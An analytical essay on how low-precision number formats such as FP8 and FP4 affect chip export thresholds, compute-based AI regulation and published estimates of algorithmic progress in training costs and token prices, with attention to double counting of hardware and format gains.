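An exporter has to classify a chip before knowing what the buyer will do with it, and can calculate its total processing performance (TPP) from the specification sheet alone. TPP is the number of trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so a single limit can cover several formats. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If exporters counted raw operations in the fastest format, a chip's score would double whenever its maker added a format half as long, and the bureau would have to keep revising its limits.

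Using the highest score across formats also makes the rule harder to evade. The GB300 performs only 160 trillion INT8 operations a second, so a rule based on INT8 alone would give it a TPP of 1,280, below every limit in 3A090. In 2006, the bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* based export limits for computers on 64-bit arithmetic alone, partly to remove "inflation introduced by short word length operands" from the previous measure. That suited scientific computing, but it would miss most of the speed that AI developers use today.

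TPP understates how useful short formats are. A chip designer can stay just below 21,000 with 1,312 trillion operations a second in 16 bits, then add 2,624 trillion in 8 bits and 5,248 trillion in 4 bits without raising the score. A buyer with good recipes for low-precision work would get much more from this chip than from one limited to 16 bits. The January rule's bandwidth limit doesn't fix this, because it counts bytes per second and shorter numbers take up fewer bytes.

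The case for counting all training operations equally, whatever their precision, is mostly practical. A developer can estimate the total from the size of the model and the amount of training text before the run ends. Weighting operations by bits would require a record of how many operations in a mixed-precision run used each format. It would also let developers lower their count by switching to fewer bits. DeepSeek-V3's count would fall from 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to about 2.1 × 10²⁴ if the 89% of operations outside attention counted half, although DeepSeek found almost no loss of quality from FP8 in its smaller test models.

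Counting operations equally regardless of precision works less well for 4-bit training, where each operation can contribute less to the finished model. 4-bit training retains 63% of effective compute, by the rough estimate for NVIDIA's 2025 recipe. A 4-bit run of 10²⁵ FLOP would then produce a model about as good as one from a 16-bit run of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but only the 4-bit model would be at the EU threshold. The EU allows developers to contest a model's classification, so they could present evidence that a 4-bit model is less capable than its FLOP count suggests.

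Faster formats also make a fixed threshold cheaper to reach. The fall from $14 million to $9.4 million in the example comes from changing the recipe on the same chips. Regulators who chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ partly to limit the rules to developers with large budgets would have to raise the threshold over time to keep covering the same group.

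## Effective-compute estimates for training

Researchers who estimate algorithmic progress mostly count operations as the EU's guidelines do, without adjusting for precision. They measure how many FLOP a model needs to reach a set level of performance, and how fast that number falls. A training recipe that makes each operation faster without changing the number of operations doesn't affect their results. Estimates in GPU-hours or dollars do include that gain, so there is a risk of counting it twice.

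### Image classifiers

Hernandez and Brown re-implemented 15 open-source image classifiers and measured the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet, a classifier from 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months.

Mixed precision contributes nothing to the 44× figure. When Narang and colleagues trained AlexNet in FP16 with the same settings as in FP32, it reached almost the same accuracy after the same number of operations. Mixed precision therefore saved no operations, although Sun and colleagues found that it made AlexNet train 1.3 times as fast on a Volta chip.

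The figure of 44 also depends on the choice of AlexNet as the target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) point out in *Revisiting algorithmic progress* that early models can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better algorithms look unimportant. For a hard target, early models might need an almost unlimited amount. In their data, the compute needed halves every 7.7 months for a target of 60% accuracy and every 0.7 months for 88%.

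Their full paper avoids a single target. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, fitted an equation to the published results of more than 100 models, with accuracy depending on compute, the number of training images and the year. In this equation, a model from a given year performs as if it had

**effective compute = FLOP × e^((a ÷ c) × (year − 2012))**

where *a* measures how much accuracy improves with the passing of a year and *c* how much it improves with more compute. The fitted values are 0.159 and 0.154, so effective compute doubles in about 8 months. Averaging over resampled data gives 9 months, with a 95% range of 4 to 25.

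Erdil and Besiroglu believe that their method also captures "software-for-hardware" gains, such as faster versions of NVIDIA's cuBLAS and cuDNN libraries. Hernandez and Brown would miss these because they ran old and new models with the same modern software. But a faster library doesn't reduce the number of operations. It can affect the result mainly where Erdil and Besiroglu inferred a model's compute from its training time and the chips' peak speed, a hardware-based method that the EU's guidelines also allow. When they had no better figure for utilization, they often assumed 30%. A gain from a faster number format can enter the estimate in the same way, and it can look like an algorithmic gain or a loss depending on which peak speed is used. If a classifier takes 100 days to train on one V100 in FP32, at a true utilization of 30%, it uses 4.1 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Mixed precision leaves the number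 of operations unchanged but makes the run 2.9 times as fast, so it takes 34 days. An analyst who multiplies the shorter time by the FP32 peak and 30% gets 1.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which makes mixed precision look like an algorithmic gain of 2.9×. Using the tensor-core peak and 30% gives 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which makes it look like a loss of 2.7×.

The effect on the 9-month figure is probably small, since most of the compute estimates come from the model's architecture and the amount of training data rather than from running time.

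The same paper divides improvements in accuracy among algorithms, compute and data, and attributes roughly 45% each to algorithms and compute. A gain from a shorter number format counts as compute here, because it lets a developer perform more operations for the same money.

### Language models since 2012

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), applied a similar method to text. They collected results for more than 400 language models on three standard collections of text, and about 231 came with enough information to use. For each one they needed the test perplexity, the publication date, the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. They assumed that better algorithms make a model behave as if it were larger and had trained on more text:

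**N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))**

**D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))**

**L = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D_eff^(−β) + E**

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which algorithms improve the use of parameters and data. The other symbols mean the same as in the scaling law for precision. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. It grows at the rate g_N + g_D even if developers use no more FLOP.

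The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a range of roughly 2 to 22 months. Extrapolating that rate from 2014 to 2023 gives an efficiency gain of 22,000×, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Ho and colleagues caution that no comparison in their data directly shows a gain of even 10,000×.

They include "software frameworks" among the algorithmic improvements they want to understand, but neither a faster framework nor an 8-bit recipe that preserves quality changes any of the four quantities they recorded. The recipe's gain is part of the millionfold growth in physical compute, since cheaper operations let developers perform more of them.

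A low-precision recipe that loses some quality lowers the effective-compute estimate, even if it makes training cheaper. In Kumar and colleagues' scaling law for precision, the effective parameter count shrinks as the number of bits falls. By the rough estimate given earlier, NVIDIA's 2025 recipe for 4-bit training retains 63% of effective compute. At a halving time of 8 months, a developer who adopted it would appear to have lost about five months of algorithmic progress. Yet on a GB200, training to the same loss in BF16 would cost that developer about 1.7 times as much.

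### Where the 22,000 came from

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce this gain. They trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. No single replacement raised the compute needed by as much as a factor of 2.

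The components improved efficiency less together than their separate gains implied. The modern Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, but multiplying the individual gains predicts 21.7 times. The interaction term is therefore 7.9 ÷ 21.7, or 0.36, close to the one third in the example of loss scaling and BF16. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that when one part of a modern design is replaced, the replacement fits poorly with the rest, which makes the original part seem more valuable than it is. An analyst who multiplies algorithmic gains together can thus overcount even before including any hardware factor.

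Gains measured in small models could not account for a gain of 22,000×, so the researchers tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million parameters. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9× at a high loss and 29× at a lower one, and they extrapolated this trend to 2023 compute budgets.

| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 budgets |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352× |
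| Training on more text for each parameter ("Chinchilla" scaling) | 3.7× |
| Everything else in the calculation | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the top two rows account for 88% of the total. The largest Transformer run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and the estimate extrapolates from there to a 2023 budget 65,000 times larger. A 25% change in how much faster Transformers improve with compute moves the total to anywhere from 485× to 35,860×, and extending the curves differently moves it even further. The share that depends on scale is more robust than the total.

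For these experiments, the researchers used a software profiler to count the operations on one small batch, then multiplied that count by the number of training steps. They ran the models on V100s, where 16-bit training would have saved time without changing the count. They acknowledge that some advances "reduce wall-clock time and energy without changing FLOP counts". They give FlashAttention as an example, but low-precision training fits the description equally well.

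Low precision can indirectly raise the measured algorithmic gain because that gain depends on scale. In the fitted curves, the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows roughly as the 0.39 power of the Transformer's compute. If an 8-bit recipe lets a developer perform 1.5 times as many operations for the same money, the advantage rises by a factor of 1.5^0.39, or 1.17. The developer's effective compute, measured against LSTMs, then grows by a factor of 1.76, although the algorithm is unchanged. The extra 17% disappears if the baseline is an ordinary Transformer.

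Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved by only about 20×, less than the 32× they expect from ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. Whether algorithms trail hardware depends on the number format used to measure chip speed. By Dally's figures, the fastest NVIDIA chip of 2022 was 17 times as fast as that of 2012 in FP32 on general-purpose units, which would put algorithms slightly ahead. The 2022 chip was about 250 times as fast when its 16-bit speed on tensor cores is compared with the older chip's FP32 speed, which would put algorithms far behind.

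### Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year

Epoch AI reviews these estimates and several later ones in its 2026 newsletter post. It defines software progress as the fall in training compute needed for a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. Central estimates for pre-training range from about 3× to 16× a year. The author's best guess, which includes post-training (the further training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant), is 10× a year, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

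According to the post, the evidence is weak. One of the author's papers relies on the assumption that every company has equally good software at any given time. A critic argues that this assumption could bias the result, and that growth might be up to nine times slower than the paper's estimate. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, can also distort the count, because analysts usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

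At 10× a year, the gain over the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 would be about a millionfold. Epoch AI doubts that changes in model design could explain a gain that large and attributes much of it to better data and to improvements that grow with scale. DeepSeek's FP8 training accounts for none of it because it did not change the number of operations.

Omitting a format gain matters less the faster software improves. A 1.5× speedup equals about two months of progress if software improves 10× a year, and seven months if it improves 2× a year. The omission could matter when comparing two training runs a year apart, but in a decade-long forecast, uncertainty about the rate of software progress is a much bigger problem.

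Multiplying the 10× by Epoch AI's figure of 49% annual growth in price-performance implies that training cost falls about 15× a year. Because Epoch's figure measures performance in bit-operations, the result leaves out most of the gain from 8-bit training.

### GPT-3 in FLOP and in GPU-hours

The early-2024 post that put progress since GPT-3 at 170× in FLOP and 414× in GPU-hours is useful because it does the same calculation in both units. It estimates what OpenAI would have needed in early 2024 to train a model as good as GPT-3, the company's 2020 large language model. Six factors determine a model's quality, and each version of the calculation divides them into the developer's resources and how efficiently it uses them.

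| Factor | FLOP version | GPU-hour version |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Resources | Resources |
| Peak speed of each chip in 16 bits | Resources | Resources |
| Length of the run | Resources | Resources |
| Hardware efficiency (utilization and number format) | Resources | Efficiency |
| Algorithms | Efficiency | Efficiency |
| Data quality | Efficiency | Efficiency |

Only hardware efficiency changes sides, and effective compute is the same in both versions.

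The post estimates a gain for each kind of improvement:

- 2.5× from refinements to the Transformer
- 2.5× from mixture-of-experts designs
- 3.5× from methods OpenAI has not published
- 3× from Chinchilla scaling
- 2.2× from better data
- 2.5× from hardware efficiency

The totals come from drawing random values from a range around each number, so they are somewhat higher than the result of multiplying the numbers directly. Nobody had trained such a model, and the figure for unpublished methods is largely a guess based on the performance and prices of OpenAI's products.

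The 2.5× gain in hardware efficiency need not include any gain from lower-precision number formats. Utilization rose from 19.6% of the chips' peak in GPT-3's training to 46.2% in the training of Google's PaLM two years later, which is a 2.4× gain by itself. The post also cites a report of 60% faster training in FP8. But FlashAttention 2, then the fastest way to compute attention, didn't work in FP8, so a developer had to choose between them. If the 2.5× did include a factor of 1.6 from FP8, better utilization would account for only the remaining 1.6.

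The estimate also caps hardware efficiency at 4.7× to keep utilization below 100%. That limit makes sense for 16-bit training, but an FP8 run could in principle exceed 100% of a chip's 16-bit peak, because the FP8 units are twice as fast.

At peak 16-bit throughput, an H100 does as much computation in an hour as a V100 does in 7.9 hours. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 V100s for 14.8 days, or 3.55 million V100-hours. Dividing that by 7.9 and then by 414 gives about 1,080 H100-hours, which is less than an hour on the post's hypothetical cluster of 1,264 H100s.

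Pairing the same two efficiency figures with other hardware factors would give different answers. The table assumes that an analyst who uses the 170× figure keeps utilization at GPT-3's level, 19.6% of whichever peak the hardware factor is based on.

| Hardware factor, V100 to H100 | 170× fewer FLOP | 414× fewer GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peaks: 7.9 | 2,640 H100-hours | 1,080 H100-hours |
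| 16-bit peak to 8-bit peak: 15.8 | 1,320 H100-hours | 540 H100-hours |

The post's definitions support only the top right figure. The top left figure omits the 2.5× gain in hardware efficiency. The bottom right figure counts any gain from 8-bit training twice, because it uses the H100's 8-bit speed and then applies an efficiency gain that already includes 8-bit training. The bottom left figure is close to correct partly by luck, because the doubling of peak speed happens to be close to the gain in hardware efficiency.

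### Amodei's compute multiplier

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, measures progress in dollars using "compute multipliers". An innovation with a multiplier of 2 lets a developer reach a given score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million. The innovation can be a change to the model's architecture or a way of running the model more efficiently on its hardware, so a low-precision recipe counts. Amodei says that AI companies often find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10.

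He contrasts this with his team's 2020 estimate of 1.68× a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's 16-month doubling time. He says that figure "doesn't take efficiency and hardware into account" and guesses that the rate is now about 4× a year. He adds that new generations of hardware have the same effect as a multiplier. It is unclear whether the 4× includes hardware gains. If it does, and chips improve by 1.3× to 1.5× a year, software accounts for about 2.7× to 3.1× a year.

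In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes doubts Amodei's figure of 4× a year, which compounds to about 16,000× over seven years. Readers replied that Amodei was describing the current rate, not the whole period. Byrnes accepts this in part but thinks the claim still implies at least 3,000×, since three of the rare tenfold multipliers would already make 1,000×. He attributes only about 10× to improvements in the core learning method since the Transformer.

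He suspects that some of the difference comes from double counting. In one of his examples, a company buys a chip with faster low-precision units and then records the recipe for using them as algorithmic progress. In another, the format doesn't change. A company training at 60% utilization doubles its number of chips, and connecting them causes delays that reduce utilization to 40%. Its engineers then bring utilization back to 60% and record a 1.5× gain. The company's computing power has only doubled, but multiplying the two factors gives 3×.

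Work like this is nearly invisible from outside. A reader's comment under the post lists utilization of 30% for a 2019 training run on one V100, 46% for PaLM in 2022 and 38–43% for Llama 3.1 in 2024. DeepSeek-V3 is in the same range, at 38.9% of its chips' 16-bit peak, even though FP8 should have raised that percentage. Byrnes compares the engineers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to run to stay in the same place.

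### When the objection holds

A company that measures costs on its own chips sees a real gain. In the invented example at the start, a developer who already owns the new chip pays $6 million with the 16-bit recipe and $4 million with the 8-bit one. The engineers who made the 8-bit recipe work have saved $2 million, and a manager deciding whether to fund them needs that number, regardless of what the old chip could do. Byrnes accepts that such a multiplier describes a real gain, and objects only to multiplying it by a figure for growth in computing power that already includes that gain.

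Byrnes's objection therefore holds for a best-format hardware series but not for a fixed-format one. For his own hardware trend, he uses Epoch AI's 30% a year, which probably leaves out the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit formats. Multiplying the gain from the company's low-precision recipe by that trend would count the gain only once.

Number formats also can't explain most of a 3,000-fold claim. Sixteen-bit training on tensor cores made ResNet-50 about 2.9 times as fast, and FP8 might add another 1.5×. The combined 4.4× is less than a fifth of 3,000× on a logarithmic scale. Counting these gains twice could inflate the claim by a factor of 4.4 at most, unless Anthropic's recipes work far better than published ones. Better data and the other kinds of engineering that Byrnes lists would have to account for the rest, or the claim is too high.

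His stronger argument is that gains from such work have a ceiling on any given chip, because utilization can't exceed 100% and a number can't have fewer than one bit. A developer might correctly measure a 1.5× gain this year from an 8-bit recipe, but a forecaster who extended that rate for ten years would be assuming nine more recipes of equal value. New chips can raise the ceiling, which makes algorithmic and hardware gains hard to separate. Another reader commented that using a new chip's features is itself an optimization.

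### Where each estimate belongs

The table shows what happens to the gain from a shorter format when an analyst multiplies each estimate by a hardware trend. For FLOP-based estimates, the right-hand column assumes that the analyst also uses the utilization achieved in that format.

| Estimate | Resource measured | Fixed-format hardware series | Best-format hardware series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 44× in seven years | FLOP | Omitted | Counted once |
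| Erdil and Besiroglu, 2× in 9 months | FLOP, sometimes inferred from running time | Mostly omitted | Mostly counted once |
| Ho and colleagues, 2× in 8 months | FLOP | Omitted | Counted once |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 3,360× in total | FLOP | Omitted | Counted once |
| Epoch AI, about 10× a year | FLOP | Omitted | Counted once |
| Retraining GPT-3, 170× | FLOP | Omitted | Counted once |
| Retraining GPT-3, 414× | GPU-hours, converted at 16-bit peaks | Counted once | Counted twice |
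| Amodei, about 4× a year, if measured on the same chips | Dollars | Counted once | Counted twice |
| Amodei, about 4× a year, if it includes new chips | Dollars | Counted once, but the chips' 16-bit gain counted twice | Counted twice, with the rest of the hardware gain |

These pairings matter only to an analyst who estimates training compute from spending and FLOP per dollar. Ho and colleagues instead took the growth in physical compute from records of training runs, which already reflect the formats developers used. For example, DeepSeek-V3's 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP includes every operation that FP8 made affordable. Multiplying that figure by a FLOP-based estimate of algorithmic progress therefore counts the FP8 gain once, without a hardware series.

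## Dividing the fall in token prices

Most estimates of algorithmic progress in training count FLOP. AI companies rarely publish how many operations or chip-hours it takes to answer a question, but they do publish what they charge. In *The Price of Progress* (November 2025, revised March 2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues use these prices to estimate that algorithms make trained models about 3× cheaper to use each year. They divide the rate at which the price of a given level of quality falls by the gain from cheaper hardware, and attribute the remainder to algorithms. Any hardware-related gain missing from the hardware figure is therefore counted as algorithmic.

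### The price of a test score

The researchers took token prices from Internet Archive copies, saved between April 2024 and November 2025, of pages from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. For each model they used the lowest price that any provider offered. They took each model's test scores and the number of tokens it used from Epoch AI's benchmark data. Multiplying tokens by price gives the cost of running the whole test.

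The number of tokens matters because newer models often write long chains of reasoning. Suppose an older model costs $2 per million tokens and uses 1 million tokens on a test, while a newer one costs $1 per million and uses 5 million. The price per token has halved, but the test costs $5 instead of $2. This is one reason Gundlach and colleagues find slower progress than an earlier Epoch AI study, which put the fall in token prices at 10× to 1,000× a year for a fixed level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues' study also covers a later period and many more models.

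They used three tests: GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified (software engineering). GPQA-Diamond has the most data, with 138 prices for 93 models, because a model whose price changes enters the data again. SWE-bench Verified has only 21 prices, almost all for closed models. For each test, the researchers fitted the equation

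**log(price of the test) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time in years + error**

The logit of a score is ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). It gives more weight to gains near the top of the scale, so going from 85% to 95% counts about three times as much as going from 50% to 60%. The coefficient β₂ is the yearly change in log price for models with the same score. A value of −1.53 means the price falls by a factor of 4.6 (e^1.53) each year.

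### Which models to include

A closed model's price includes whatever margin its developer can charge. Any company can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The algorithmic estimate therefore relies on open-weight models. It also excludes every model that an earlier one beats on both score and price, which leaves the models that offered the best value when they appeared.

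The table gives the yearly fall in price before and after the adjustment for hardware.

| Test | Models | Before | After | 90% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Open-weight, best value | 4.60× | 3.22× | 1.54–6.75 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Open-weight, all | 1.21× | 0.85× | 0.42–1.70 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Open and closed, best value | 5.32× | 3.72× | 1.71–8.07 |
| AIME | Open-weight, best value | 4.68× | 3.28× | 1.36–7.89 |
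| AIME | Open-weight, all | 2.66× | 1.86× | 0.96–3.61 |
| AIME | Open and closed, best value | 11.66× | 8.17× | 3.68–18.14 |

Without the best-value filter, the adjusted GPQA-Diamond figure for all open-weight models is below 1, which would mean that algorithms got worse. The researchers suggest that many developers had other goals, such as speed or skills that these tests don't measure. That is plausible, and a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model cares only about the best-value group. But the filter also steepens the trend, because it removes later models that were poor value and keeps the earliest ones, which have no older models in the data to be compared with.

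### Multiplying by 0.7 or dividing by 1.3

For hardware, the paper uses Rahman's trend, a 30% yearly rise in performance per dollar. The paper describes this as a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a fixed amount of performance, and so multiplies 4.60 by 0.7 to get 3.22. But a 30% rise in performance per dollar lowers that cost by only 23%, to 1 ÷ 1.3 of its previous level. Dividing 4.60 by 1.3 gives 3.54.

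Multiplying by 0.7 is equivalent to assuming that hardware improves by 43% a year. The error is small compared with the width of the interval, which runs from 1.54 to 6.75. That interval is too narrow, because it is the unadjusted interval multiplied by 0.7, which ignores uncertainty in the hardware rate.

Epoch AI's notes on the 30% series explain how it handles server costs and inflation, but not which number format it uses. The best clue is a companion trend in Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, which measures speed in 16-bit operations, finds a similar trend in 32-bit ones, and describes new number formats and tensor cores as "additional improvements". The price series therefore probably uses a fixed format, either 16 or 32 bits, and leaves out the gain from moving to 8 or 4 bits.

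Epoch AI's bit-operations series covers almost the same years as the token prices. It grows by 49% a year and also leaves out most of the gain from shorter number formats. Dividing the fall in token prices by 1.49 leaves a factor of 3.09. Chips bought in 2025 delivered 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024, and dividing by 1.91 instead would leave only 2.4. That probably overcorrects, since providers also serve models on chips they bought earlier.

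### Why a shorter format counts as algorithmic

Suppose a provider uses a good method to switch a model from 16 bits to 8 and passes on the saving. The model's score barely changes, so the regression records the same quality at a lower price. A hardware trend measured at a fixed number format doesn't include this saving, so dividing the fall in price by that trend leaves the saving in the remainder. This happens whether the saving came from reading fewer bytes, which works on old chips, or from 8-bit arithmetic units, which only newer chips have.

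Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues accept this in an earlier post, *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?*, where they write that their algorithmic category can include "innovations that do not strictly save FLOPS" and give quantization as an example. *The Price of Progress*, however, defines algorithmic progress as a fall in the number of operations a task needs. Quantization leaves that number unchanged, so the 3.22× figure covers more than the paper's own definition.

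The data may also overstate the performance of quantized models. Each score comes from Epoch AI's tests, while the price comes from the cheapest provider. If that provider serves the model at lower precision than the version Epoch AI tested, the data combine the price of one version with the score of a better one.

The earlier post avoided part of the problem by comparing what providers charged for old and new models in mid-2025. All the prices reflected the same generation of hardware, so no hardware adjustment was necessary. If every provider had moved from 16 bits to 8, old and new models would both have become cheaper, and the gain would have cancelled out. The gain would have remained only where newer models run in fewer bits than older ones, as OpenAI's gpt-oss models do.

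By this method, open-weight prices fell 3× to 4× a year in a regression and about 12× a year when the researchers grouped models by score. These rates are close to 3.22× or well above it, but this is at most weak evidence that shorter formats contributed little, because the post used a different test and counted price per token. Providers also have little reason to keep optimizing old models, which makes new ones look better by comparison. *The Price of Progress* reports that some old models became more expensive when cheap providers stopped hosting them.

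### A hypothetical switch from 16 bits to 8

No public record shows which formats providers used in these 19 months, so the size of the format gain is unknown. A hypothetical case shows how much it could matter. Suppose that all serving moved from 16 bits to 8 between April 2024 and November 2025, and that prices fell by the full factor of 2. Spread evenly over 19 months, that is

**2^(12 ÷ 19) = 1.55× a year**

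Dividing 3.22 by 1.55 leaves about 2.1× a year for everything else. The table repeats the calculation for other price falls. The last row corresponds to a move from 16 bits to 4 with the full saving passed on.

| Price fall from shorter formats over 19 months | Per year | Remainder, starting from 3.22× | Remainder, starting from 3.54× |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 3.22× | 3.54× |
| 1.3× | 1.18× | 2.73× | 3.00× |
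| 2× | 1.55× | 2.08× | 2.29× |
| 4× | 2.40× | 1.34× | 1.48× |

In the 2× case, the interval around 3.22 shifts to roughly 1.0 to 4.4, so the data would be consistent with no other algorithmic progress. The result also depends on when providers switched. If all of them had switched at once halfway through, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced prices would show a fall of 1.9× a year from the switch alone, leaving a remainder of 1.7×.

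The full factor of 2 is probably too high for a switch from 16 bits to 8 in this period. The H100 could multiply FP8 numbers before April 2024, and the data use the cheapest provider for each model, which probably switched early. A move to 4 bits more likely happened during the period, because that is when Blackwell chips and open-weight models released in 4 bits arrived.

Prices of weaker models give another reason to doubt the full factor. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA-Diamond score, prices in the lowest group fell by only 1.7× a year. Hardware at 1.3× and the hypothetical switch at 1.55× would together have cut prices by 2.0×, without any other progress. Either the switch saved less than 1.55×, or it happened earlier, or providers of weak models kept some of the saving. Prices in the highest group fell by 31× a year. A shorter format can't explain the difference between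 the groups, because it should make strong and weak models cheaper by broadly similar factors.

Leaving the format gain in the remainder causes no error if an analyst multiplies the remainder by a fixed-format hardware trend. In the hypothetical case, the total fall of 4.6× a year is the product of 1.3× from hardware at a fixed format, 1.55× from the shorter format and 2.29× from everything else. The remainder of 3.54× includes the last two factors, and multiplying it by 1.3 gives back 4.6. If the analyst instead used a best-format hardware trend of 2.0× a year, which includes the whole 1.55×, the result would be 7.1× a year because the format gain would be counted twice.

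### Distillation and price wars

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes accepts the figure of 3× a year for serving but attributes most of it to distillation, without giving a measurement of distillation's share. As developers' largest models improve, the small models distilled from them reach scores that used to require a much bigger model. This fits the steep price falls among high-scoring models, for which Gundlach and colleagues mention distillation and mixture-of-experts designs as possible causes.

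Distillation reduces the operations needed to answer a question, so it fits the paper's definition of algorithmic progress. But part of the saving comes from extra spending on training the large model. The price of the small model's tokens may not include that cost, especially if the developer gives the weights away and another company hosts them.

The effects of distillation and quantization can be roughly separated by splitting the price into the number of parameters a model uses and the cost per parameter. Distillation reduces the number of parameters, and quantization reduces the cost of each one. Gundlach and colleagues tried this in their earlier post and found a relatively small fall in cost per parameter among high-quality models, which is evidence against a large gain from number formats in those models. But the split is rough because they divided the price by total parameters, so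 a mixture-of-experts model, with few active parameters, looks cheap per parameter even if its number format is the same.

Competition could account for another part of the fall. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds a break in the price trend in May 2024, one month into the period that *The Price of Progress* covers. It links the break to OpenAI's release of GPT-4o and the launch of DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14 per million input tokens, and argues that competition drove prices down faster from then on. Restricting the data to open-weight models removes this effect only if their hosts were already charging close to cost. If the hosts cut their margins in response to competition, the resulting price drop is counted as algorithmic progress.

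Du's breakdown assigns 103.7% of the fall in costs to a technology residual and −0.9% to GPU hardware. Taken literally, these figures mean that hardware made no contribution, although chips delivered far more operations per dollar by the end of the period. The residual includes quantization by definition, along with mixture-of-experts designs and faster attention, and it may also include much of the hardware gain. The study uses a price history of 62 records compiled by hand, so the precise percentages deserve little weight.

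### A comparison in watts

*The Price of Progress* supports its result with a figure of 3.1× from Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*. They tested models that fit on a personal computer or workstation on about a million questions, and divided the share answered correctly by the power used. The figure covers two years, from 2023 to 2025, so it amounts to about 1.8× a year, well below 3×.

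| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | gpt-oss-120b |
| Chip | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | Apple M4 Max |
| Share of questions answered correctly | 23.2% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3×, which the researchers divide into 3.1× from models and 1.7× from hardware. The 3.1× is the ratio of the two models' accuracies (71.3 ÷ 23.2), so it measures how much more often the newer model was right. *The Price of Progress* instead measures how much cheaper the same score became. The two can differ widely. A small gain in accuracy might save little money on an easy test, but on a hard test it might let users replace a model that costs ten times as much.

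Accuracy per joule, which also takes account of how long each answer takes, shows a total gain of 18×, with the same 3.1× from models and 5.9× from hardware. Since the model factor is only the ratio of accuracies, a change in model design that saved time or energy would count as hardware progress here but as algorithmic progress in the price study.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues don't say in the main text that they held precision fixed. The two models in the table probably both ran with 4-bit weights. Mixtral's 47 billion parameters would need 94 GB in 16 bits, but the Quadro has only 24 GB of memory, and they note that the model fits on it in FP4. If both models did run in 4 bits, the 3.1× includes no gain from shorter formats and can't be used to work out how much of the 3.22× comes from them. Precision certainly affected energy use, since they report that FP4 cut it by a factor of 3 to 3.5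 per step in precision. They also ran one question at a time, while commercial providers answer many together.

### A forecast built on the 3.22

The estimate has already entered a forecast of how AI might speed up its own development. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could cause progress to keep accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. In his model, this requires two conditions. AI has to take over research tasks fast enough, and the cost of running it on those tasks has to fall fast enough. He expresses the second condition as

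**efficiency returns = growth in efficiency ÷ growth in research effort**

and progress can accelerate only if the result is above 1. Both rates are in natural logarithms, so 3.22× a year becomes ln(3.22), or 1.17.

Tadepalli gives that figure half the weight in his estimate of efficiency growth. He splits the other half equally among three training estimates: 0.99 from Ho and colleagues' study of language models, 0.92 from Erdil and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, and 0.09 from the part of Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' result that doesn't depend on scale. The weighted average is 0.92. Research staff at leading AI companies grew at a rate of 0.86, so the efficiency returns are 0.92 ÷ 0.86, or 1.07, just above the threshold.

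The pool mixes two ways of counting. The three training estimates are in FLOP and omit nearly all of the gain from shorter number formats, while the price-based estimate includes it. Tadepalli treats the price-based figure as the fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score, after removing hardware gains. He also estimates the hardware part at about 1.3× a year, but 1.3 × 3.22 is only 4.2, and prices fell by a factor of 4.6.

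Changing only the price-based rate moves the result to either side of the threshold:

| Price-based rate | Efficiency growth after pooling | Efficiency returns |
|---|---|---|
| 3.22×, as published | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| 3.54×, dividing by 1.3 | 0.97 | 1.12 |
| 2.08×, without the hypothetical 2× format gain | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The returns fall to 1 when the price-based rate is about 2.87×. If shorter formats lowered prices by a factor of only 1.2 over the 19 months, that would account for the difference between 2.87× and 3.22×.

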